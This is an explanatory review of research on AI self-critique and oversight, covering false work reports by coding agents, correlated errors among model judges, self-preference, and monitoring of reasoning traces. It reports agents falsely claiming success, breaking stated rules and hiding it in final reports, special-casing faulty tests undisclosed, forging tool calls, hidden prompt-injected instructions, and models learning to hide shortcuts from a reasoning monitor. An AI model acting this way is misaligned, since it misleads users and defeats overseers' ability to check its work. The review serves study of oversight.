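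Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports, so these rates don't apply to agent work in general. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a much lower rate from Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the two models. The rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6%, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have finished in 39% of all its runs. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the system card also covers 886 sessions of internal use and describes Mythos 5 skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

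In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents gave developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a database whose tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and, without testing it, announced that they would now exist. It re-examined the code only after the user restarted the server and the same errors appeared. It then found that the code discarded every command, because each block of commands began with a comment.

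Yang and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compare the reports with the records of the agents' work. When asked only to find false claims, it detected 60% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of the accurate claims. Their own system, FaithDetector, which looks for the specific kinds of problem they had identified, detected 87% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 2% of the accurate ones, raising d′ from about 2.0 to 3.1. The agents' own records therefore contained the evidence against most of the false claims, and looking for specific problems uncovered more of it than a general request did. This fits the prediction about lapses, although the checker was reviewing other agents' work.

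### Sincere and knowing false reports

An agent may report success because it wrongly concluded that it succeeded, or despite having evidence that it failed. Better self-critique could correct the first kind of error, but in the second case the agent already has the evidence that another check would find.

The agent in the database case seems sincere, since it had a plausible reason to expect its fix to work. The file reviews are harder to interpret, and Smyth and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion about intent. An agent that delegates reading to other agents may believe what they report, and the researchers quote Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". But losing track of a file or two cannot explain why agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly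 all of it.

A third possibility, besides honest misjudgement and deliberate lying, is that training rewarded reports that sounded finished, so models learned to end tasks that way whatever had happened. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) leaves a similar question open for embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. Some reported success after making no progress, and the test could not show whether they had misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to stop.

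Other settings give clearer evidence that models knowingly state falsehoods. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more likely than its recent predecessors to assert something it knows to be false when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) asks it to and it judges the harm to be low. Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had expected a scorer to read the transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 contained forged tool calls, which are hard to produce by honest mistake. Neither finding shows how often models knowingly make false reports in ordinary work.

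### Errors that leave no trace in the count

Most analyses of agents' failures count only the errors that the agent did not correct, just as Barker counted only medication errors that the nurses had not already caught. Benchek and colleagues graded final answers, so an agent that picked the wrong account and then corrected the mistake would not appear among the 74 failures. Their percentages therefore describe only uncorrected errors, and a type of error can be common among these because models make it often or because they rarely catch it.

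Traces show some of the errors that models catch, but not those they repair without mentioning them, as Phan and colleagues' models often did. They also contain errors that never affect the result. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contained an error but ended in the right answer, all of which a study that starts from wrong answers would miss. In eight, the model either repaired the error or made it in a line of thought it was only exploring. Seven errors concerned side issues, and another seven were calculation errors that did not change the conclusion. In the remaining two, the model had no valid argument and reached the right answer by luck.

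Undetected errors are a bigger problem, since a user who accepts a false report has no reason to record a failure. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing their 435 reports at random instead of relying on complaints, but they could not decide some claims from the records. Planting defects comes closest to giving a full count, because the researchers know what there is to find. In Smyth and colleagues' reviews, even agents that had opened every file missed about a third of the defects. Those defects were in other people's files, however, and no comparable count exists for defects that agents introduce themselves.

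## Tests of outside reviewers

A second check is most likely to find errors the first one missed if it uses information that whoever produced the work did not have. Tools, people and other models add different information, so each can reveal some kinds of error and not others.

### What tools can check

Checking the translator's tax return with a calculator would reveal no errors, because her sums are right for the figures she entered. Comparing it with her bank statements would expose the mistyped income and perhaps the forgotten pension payments. Only a check against the tax rules would expose the old mileage rate and the untaxed grant, and she has no reason to look up the rules because she has no reason to doubt her understanding of them.

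Running a program to check it has similar limits. A slip such as a misspelt variable name usually makes the program crash, but an omitted feature shows up only if one of the tests covers it. If a model writes both the program and its tests, it can build the same misreading of the request into both, and the tests will pass. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how models use feedback in words, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) add that a model can receive an accurate error report and still blame the wrong part of its work. They also note that such checks work only in fields where there is a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

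Retrieving a source helps most with false facts, including those that a model repeats in every sample, because the source doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Retrieval fails if the source is wrong or describes a different person with the same name, or if the model looks up only the claims it already has low confidence in.

A proof checker is the strictest of these tools. It accepts a proof written in a formal language such as Lean only if every step follows logically, so it rejects algebra slips and misapplied theorems. But it cannot confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended, so someone still has to compare that statement with the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. Someone who translates an ordinary formula without knowing this may prove a different theorem. The checker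 will also accept a proof of any conclusion, even an absurd one, if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction.

### People who read a model's critique

People can judge whether work serves its purpose, but they are slow, as they were when marking solutions for Hard2Verify. A model's critique could save human reviewers time by pointing them to likely problems.

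William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Their models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead readers. The results also suggested that the models could detect some flaws that they did not include in their critiques.

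In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

Outside reviewers may help newer models less. Claude Opus 5.5 raised very few false alarms in Theron's test, although it had reference solutions, which are seldom available for code and essays.

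### How often different models make the same error

A second model is much cheaper than a human expert, but it may make the same errors as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% of the time. For 71 models on questions with four options, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

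Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of the questions, nearly always because both are right. If they agree on 90% instead, κ, which measures agreement beyond that expected level, is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that κ rose with accuracy.

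Both studies assume that every wrong option is equally attractive, which makes the expected agreement too low. If one option reflects a common misunderstanding, two models may choose it without being especially alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than expected, averaging about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Some of this excess may come from questions that are hard for every model.

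Tieman and Markou also measured how similarly two models write, using a compression program that shortens two texts more when they share patterns. The score for shared wrong answers was 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for those that wrote least alike. A developer could use this measure to look for a reviewer with different weaknesses, but they did not test whether a reviewer chosen this way catches more errors.

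Tan and colleagues reported a much lower overlap for self-consistent errors, 9.6%, partly because they calculated it differently. Their figure is a share of all the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, including those that Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly or answered differently from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong.

The difference can be large. Suppose Llama answers 60 of 100 such questions correctly, gives varying answers to 20, and repeats one wrong answer on each of the other 20. If Qwen also repeats a wrong answer on each of those last 20, and it matches Llama's on ten, the overlap is 10% of all questions but 50% of those on which both models repeat an error. The models in Tan and colleagues' test also answered without seeing a list of options, so two unrelated wrong answers would hardly ever match, and even 9.6%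 is probably far above chance.

On multiple-choice questions, models from different companies do repeat the same errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 models and two of three Claude models shared confident wrong answers to science questions more often than chance would predict, though the sample was small.

An overlap like the one Tan and colleagues measured is more informative for choosing a reviewer than agreement among shared errors, because it covers all of the author's repeated errors, including those on questions the reviewer can answer.

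### What a second model misses

When several models agree on a wrong answer, the error is often a shared assumption. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes four such cases among four models. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole instead of the expected energy per gram. In another, they named the right molecule but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure. Arithmetic slips would have produced four different answers. Four cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a second model is better at catching slips than rule-based mistakes that come from a common convention.

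Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the errors it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever it had made an error. A reviewer weaker than the model it reviews can therefore reject correct answers as well as miss errors.

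Judges that read and assess each answer have a similar bias. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama had scored 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

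Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models decide which of two answers was better, on 400 pairs with known labels. From the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, they calculated how many independent judges a panel of n was worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | ρ | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
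|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The errors of strong models from different companies were about as closely correlated as those of the three Gemini models, so switching to another company's model did not make the errors more independent. Pairing a strong model with a small open one did, with a correlation of only 0.07. However, the full panel was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so a reviewer with independent errors is of little use if it makes too many.

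### When the answer key is wrong

All of these figures depend on labels marking the right answers, and the labels contain errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of those questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right.

Graders can also reject a right answer because of its form. *LLMs as a Jury* initially found six apparent unanimous errors, two more than its final count of four. In one of those two, the models had answered "1, 2, and 4" and the key had "1, 2, 4". Expert solutions can also be wrong. In TheoPhysEval, a test of research calculations in theoretical physics that Chandra and colleagues published in October 2026, several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right because the model had found errors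 in the human solutions.

Faulty labels matter most for strong models, because they can account for a large share of these models' few apparent errors. They also make models look more alike, since all models that answer a mislabeled item correctly appear to make the same error. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a test like Hossain and colleagues' are wrong and that each judge errs independently on 3% of the pairs. Each judge would appear 92% accurate. The correlation between two judges' apparent errors would be 0.59, and they would appear to err together about eight times as often as expected by chance.

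These figures are very close to the reported ones for GPT, Claude and Grok, although the imaginary judges share no errors. When Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation hardly moved. But they did this with small models that were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. None of this shows that the labels in their test were faulty. To find out how much the strongest models' errors really overlap, someone would have to re-examine the pairs on which all three judges were marked wrong.

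### The same work under another author's name

A reviewer that can recognise an error may still judge it leniently because of who seems to have made it. Researchers test for this by keeping the work the same and changing only its apparent author, as Tsui did with planted errors.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. When the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones.

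The researchers also hid instructions in the code files to trick models into writing insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch if the conversation presented it as the model's own earlier work. In a simulation of office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after sending the documents itself.

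This leniency was much weaker when another model had written the patch, even if the conversation presented it as the rater's own. A developer who tests a model on a fixed set of other models' work may therefore overestimate how well it will review its own.

Simply telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect. When the stated author changed, average ratings typically moved by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. That seems to conflict with *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, in which Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that labels affected ratings in all ten models they tested. The models rated sets of story ingredients that they or other models had picked from the same fixed list, so writing style could not reveal who had picked a set. A set scored about 4.9 out of 7 when it was labeled "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it was attributed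 to another language model, regardless of who had actually picked it.

The two results are closer than they look, because a shift of 0.4 on a seven-point scale is also small. Labels may matter more for stories than for code, since stories have no right answer to limit the judge's discretion. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that even a document's filename can change the marks models give it, but the changes don't consistently favour the company that made the judge.

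### Favouritism or a shared blind spot

A model can also favour its own answer without being told which one it wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. Showing which model wrote each answer made the difference slightly smaller.

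Ansari and colleagues call this self-preference, but it need not involve favouritism. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will give that dose in its answer and approve it when judging, while models that know the right dose will rank the answer lower. The comparison accounts for the answer's quality but not for beliefs that the author and the judge share because they are the same model.

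Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, came closer to separating the two explanations. They took cases where a judge had to choose between its own inferior answer and another model's better one, then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's inferior answer to the same question. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% probability of being the better choice, compared with about 29% for other models' wrong answers. Most of its apparent self-preference therefore came from difficulty in judging those questions. Qwen2.5-7B preferred other models' wrong answers to its own.

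Across all the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, this difficulty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remainder grew with model size in one family, Qwen2.5. On open-ended requests, it was about zero or below for models with up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. Most of the models tested were small and old by 2026 standards, so the unexplained share could well be larger in current ones.

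The remainder may not be favouritism either. If a judge has learned the wrong birth year for the composer, 1843, it will prefer its own answer of 1843 to another model's 1851, although both are wrong and it may not recognise the author of either. Only a comparison in which both models give the same wrong answer would rule out this explanation.

Khullar and colleagues' experiment does isolate leniency, because the same model rated the same patch under different conditions. The model was evidently capable of recognising most of the faulty patches, since it did so when they appeared in a new conversation. But a new conversation can't help when the reviewer and the author share a blind spot. To catch those errors, the reviewer needs information or abilities that the author lacks.

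The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that reasoning made judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this, and in Khullar and colleagues' tests a longer reasoning trace did not consistently reduce the leniency. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found self-preference in models trained to reason.

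### Correct feedback that models do not use

Once a reviewer has found an error, the author still has to correct it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested this step on its own. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise its text up to eight times. The table shows how often some of the models met all the rules:

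| | Exact length | Required words | Rules for sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

Neither the feedback nor the quality of the first drafts can explain these differences. The feedback was complete and correct for every model. When Llama 3.1 8B and three models of broadly similar size revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the others.

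Depending on the task, 79% to 90% of the failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues took two models that were stuck repeating drafts on exact-length tasks and removed the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation. The share of runs that produced a new draft on the next attempt rose by 42 and 49 percentage points, but the share that eventually succeeded rose by only 11 and 5. The repetition resembles the fixation of operators who keep repeating an action, except that the models had a list of everything that was still wrong, which people in a control room rarely have.

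The strongest models almost always succeeded, but the feedback in these tasks stated exactly what to change. When feedback addresses a wrong belief, the model has to give up that belief. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Feedback Friction* (2025), in which models could persist with wrong answers despite targeted critiques from a source with access to the correct answers.

Models can also be too ready to accept a correction. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with an added sentence attributing one of the options to a source. Accuracy was 49.9% with a neutral filler sentence, 84.9% when an expert supposedly favoured the right option, and 30.0% when the expert supposedly favoured a wrong one.

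On questions that Claude otherwise answered correctly, it switched to the wrong option 37% of the time when the hint supposedly came from an expert, but only 1.3% of the time when it supposedly came from an AI. The hints also differed in wording, so the source may not explain the whole gap. If the source does explain much of it, a model may ignore a second model's good advice as well as its bad advice.

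## Using self-critique in an oversight scheme

An oversight scheme is a set of checks that helps people decide which of a model's outputs to rely on. Self-critique is attractive because it needs no tool, outside source or second model. Developers use it to revise answers before users see them, to grade answers during training, to decide when to call in a person, and, after an agent finishes a task, to learn what it did.

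### Where developers use it

The trivia experiment with Gemma is an example of revision before delivery, where an error that the model misses reaches the user.

A missed error can do more harm in training, because training reinforces whatever the grader approves. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an early use of self-critique in training, Constitutional AI, in 2022. They had a model answer a request, criticise its answer using a written principle and rewrite it, and then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers using such principles, and its choices supplied the reward for further training. The principles mostly concerned harmful content. A model can check an answer against a written principle, but if the answer gives a wrong year of birth, nothing in the text contradicts it.

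Models can also learn to write whatever a grader scores highly. Yang and colleagues describe an assistant, trained with a method called SALMON, that began to add evaluations of its own answers, calling them helpful or perfect. Its developers added a principle against such self-evaluation. In another project, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicted the output of software tools inserted assurances of success, which raised its scores from the grader without making its predictions more accurate.

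Escalation means that a model hands a case to a person when its confidence is low. This works for errors in answers the model is unsure of. A falsehood it has firmly learned, or a familiar solution that no longer fits, may never reach the person.

Users who did not watch an agent perform a task can read its self-report to learn what it did. Yang and colleagues found that when users challenged a false or unsupported claim in such a report, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time users spent reading and typing.

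### What two checks leave behind

Suppose Gemma answers 1,000 trivia questions, 245 of them wrongly, and a developer delivers only the answers that Gemma accepts when it checks them. At the rates that Kumaran and colleagues measured, the self-check passes about 740 of the right answers (98%) and 167 of the wrong ones (68%). Users therefore receive 907 answers, and the share of errors falls only from 24.5% to 18.4%.

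The developer now adds a second reviewer that catches half of all errors. If its misses are independent of Gemma's, it catches half of the 167 errors Gemma missed, leaving about 83. But it may be better at catching the errors that Gemma already caught. If it catches all 78 of those, only 45 of the roughly 123 errors it catches are new, and 122 remain.

The result can be worse still if the developer measured the reviewer on different errors, such as planted ones. A reviewer that catches half of those might catch only a fifth of the errors that Gemma missed, which would leave about 133:

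| | Errors left | Answers delivered | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 245 | 1,000 | 24.5% |
| Self-check only | 167 | 907 | 18.4% |
| Plus a reviewer that catches half of the missed errors | 83 | 823 | 10.1% |
| Plus one that catches half of all errors, but mostly the same ones | 122 | 862 | 14.2% |
| Plus one that catches a fifth of the missed errors | 133 | 873 | 15.2% |

The last three rows assume that the second reviewer raises no false alarms. A developer choosing a second reviewer should test it on the errors that the self-check missed, because its detection rate on all errors can greatly overstate how many of these it will catch. Strong models often share errors, which makes the lower rows more likely.

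This measurement can take a lot of work, since someone has to find the missed errors first. With 18.4% of the accepted answers wrong, an expert would have to check about 270 of them to find 50 errors. If the model got only 20 of 1,000 answers wrong and its self-check had the same two rates, the expert would have to check about 3,600. Planting errors would take much less work, but models catch planted errors far more easily than their own.

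The same figures support using self-critique to direct human attention. Of the 93 answers that Gemma flagged, 78 were wrong, whereas 93 answers chosen at random would include only about 23 errors. The check also takes very little compute, because Gemma's verdict was a single letter. The advantage over random checking is proportionally greater when errors are rare. With 20 wrong answers in 1,000, about one in four flagged answers would be wrong, compared with one in 50 chosen at random. But the self-check would still miss most of the errors, so the developer could not treat the unflagged answers as safe.

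People may also make better use of the flags than the model does. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, but only about a third of its new answers were right. After its revisions, about 208 of 1,000 answers were wrong. If an expert had instead answered the 93 flagged questions correctly and the other answers had stayed the same, 167 would have been wrong.

### Matching checks to kinds of error

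The information that a second check should add differs for each of the four kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Suitable check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Recompute the result, preferably with a tool | Good for answers that a model or program can test directly |
| Lapse | Compare the work with a list of requirements | Incident reports from pilots; indirect evidence from models |
| Rule-based mistake | Restate the problem and solve it again without seeing the first answer | Mostly inference |
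| Knowledge-based mistake | Consult a source or an expert | Tools generally help, but few studies separate this kind of error |

The experiment with logic formulas provides the best evidence on slips. Checking a calculation with a calculator or a program is safer than asking the model to redo it, because some models repeated the same wrong calculation in every sample.

The evidence on lapses comes mainly from studies of people. In Alexander's study, routine checks revealed almost half of the forgotten steps that flight crews caught themselves. The nearest evidence for models is that Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector caught more false claims than a general request did. FaithDetector uses a list of problems that covers misreported observations, evidence that doesn't support the claim, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. However, it also has a set procedure for picking out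 claims and comparing them with the records, so the list may explain only part of the improvement.

A model that overlooked a requirement while doing the work may also overlook it when drawing up the list. A list that the user supplies, or that another reviewer derives from the original request, avoids this.

Restating the problem is the least tested of these checks. The results on altered puzzles suggest that it could help, but a model that misses the changed detail might leave it out of its restatement. A reviewer that has seen only the original request, not the answer, seems more likely to notice the detail.

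Sources and experts can supply knowledge the model lacks, but a model that decides when to consult them has the same weakness as escalation. It therefore makes sense to select some claims for checking by how much harm an error would do, regardless of how confident the model is.

A developer doesn't know in advance which kinds of error an answer contains. Recomputing figures and going through a list take little effort, so the developer can do both routinely, while experts concentrate on consequential claims and on answers that another check has flagged.

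### When the model knows it broke a rule

These checks are designed for errors, which are unintended. James Reason treated violations separately, and Alexander quotes his definition of them as the "deliberate deviation of actions from safe operating procedures". Violations usually involve motives, such as pressure from an organisation, rather than a failure to process information. Alexander left them out of her study because people who break a rule on purpose do not need help noticing that they have done so.

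Where a rule appears can affect whether a model follows it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks in seven invented organisations. In each task, a rule prevented the agent from fully reaching its goal, so it had to stop short or break the rule. When the rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32% of runs, and in 44% when the software prompted them to keep going until the work was done. When the user stated the same rule in the request, they broke it in 5% of runs without that prompt and 8.5% with it.

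The agents had rarely overlooked the rule they broke. In 98% of cases where an agent under pressure to finish broke a document rule, the rule had appeared in its records before it first used a work tool. In a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in 87.

In one task, a research grant needed two signatures and had only one. Gemma 4 12B stopped and reported this, but the software prompted it to continue. The model then noted that an exceptional payment method was only for payments a bank had returned, but used it anyway and told the user it had followed the documentation. When the user had stated the rule, the model withheld the payment even after six reminders to continue.

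Asking this model to check its reasoning for errors would not have given it any missing information, because it already had the rule and had written down why the exception did not apply. Some violations may still involve mistakes. An agent might know the rule but wrongly conclude that the user's goal overrides it. The user's goal was the most common reason agents gave for breaking a rule.

The agents' final reports were often misleading. Across 178 violations that a model judged from the records, the agent falsely claimed in 60 reports that it had complied. In another 49 it described the action without calling it a violation, and in two it left the action out. It disclosed the violation in only 67 reports (38%), usually with a justification. The sample covers only tasks on which the agent followed the rule when it wasn't under pressure to finish and broke it when it was, so these are not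 rates for violations in general.

Coding agents show a similar gap between what they know and what they report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases in which agents cheated on a test that conflicted with the specification. The agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of cases, but disclosed at least part of what it had done in only 55%. In 34%, it recognised the conflict and did not disclose what it had done.

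It isn't always clear whether an agent regards a shortcut as forbidden. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), judges classed 681 runs on machine-learning tasks as cheating. In 43% of those runs, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. A user would want to know about the shortcut even if the agent had misunderstood what counted as success rather than knowingly broken a rule.

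A model sometimes discloses a problem only when asked, so a developer who never asks may miss it. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models coding tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass. In 55 cases, a model passed by adding a special case for the faulty test, and all 55 mentioned it when Ghosh asked for a final report. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 produced 52 of these special cases and mentioned none of them before that request, mostly because they wrote no visible text. This is a small study by one researcher, and the false reports from the office agents show that models don't always answer honestly when asked.

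### Training models to confess

In late 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make honest reports more likely by training a model to add a confession to its answer. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so that admitting a fault would not reduce the reward for the answer.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave the model longer tasks with a second objective, such as booking flights only with one airline even if they cost far more, and instructed it to keep that objective confidential.

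Before the training, the model always denied having a secret objective when asked directly. Afterwards, its admissions identified the cases where it had one, with an average F1 score of 0.98 and a false alarm rate of at most 1%. If half the cases involved a secret objective, that means it failed to confess in roughly 3% to 4% of them. Getting the details was harder, and questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task.

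The training made the model more honest about its secret objectives but no less likely to carry them out. Li and colleagues counted a confession as correct if the model had received a secret objective, whether or not the model had achieved it. The test therefore measures whether a model will reveal instructions it can read in its prompt. It does not show that the model would confess to an error it had failed to notice, or to an objective it had acquired in training but could not describe.

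Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it learned in training, such as giving false answers under a narrow condition. The add-on detected all seven behaviours they had implanted, while an earlier method missed some and reported wrong ones instead. The add-on still made false reports, but about half as many as the earlier method.

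Confessions, like any other check, need a measured false alarm rate. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, including inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of answers to relevant questions. For two Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%.

A model that reports its failures well can become less likely to do so after further training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small Qwen model that admitted 68% of its failures on an arithmetic task. They repeated the same further training 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

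This training had an unpredictable effect on models' honesty but did not consistently reduce it, as the average barely changed. In one test, Feng and colleagues restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random choices that followed. The final models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

The models had learned to begin an admission of failure after a paragraph break, and adding that break made them admit failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that a verifier had found the answer wrong did not make their reporting any more consistent. The experiment can't show whether a model that reported nothing had recognised its error, but it does show that detecting a failure and starting to report it can be separate steps.

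Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. The penalty lowered task performance in the smallest models but slightly raised it in a larger one. A developer who relies on self-reports would still need to measure them again after every round of training, because honesty can change a lot while accuracy stays stable.

The test conditions may also affect the results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late training version of a model from OpenAI's o3 line. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward than the early version's did. It broke an explicit promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that rarely fails to confess in a test may therefore fail more often in work where it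 believes only success counts.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

A reasoning trace can reveal violations that a final report leaves out. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only its actions and outputs. Ghosh gives the detection rates as 95% and 60% for two kinds of cheating. But when the model was trained too hard to satisfy the monitor, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

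Google described a similar case in October 2026. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

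If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google cites this case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

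The same risk probably applies to self-critique. If training lowers a model's reward whenever it admits an error, the model can raise its reward either by making fewer errors or by admitting fewer of them. Rewarding the accuracy of the admission separately, as in OpenAI's confession training, removes the direct incentive not to admit errors. A developer would still need an outside check on a sample of the work, because the number of admitted errors could fall for either reason, fewer errors or less admission of them.
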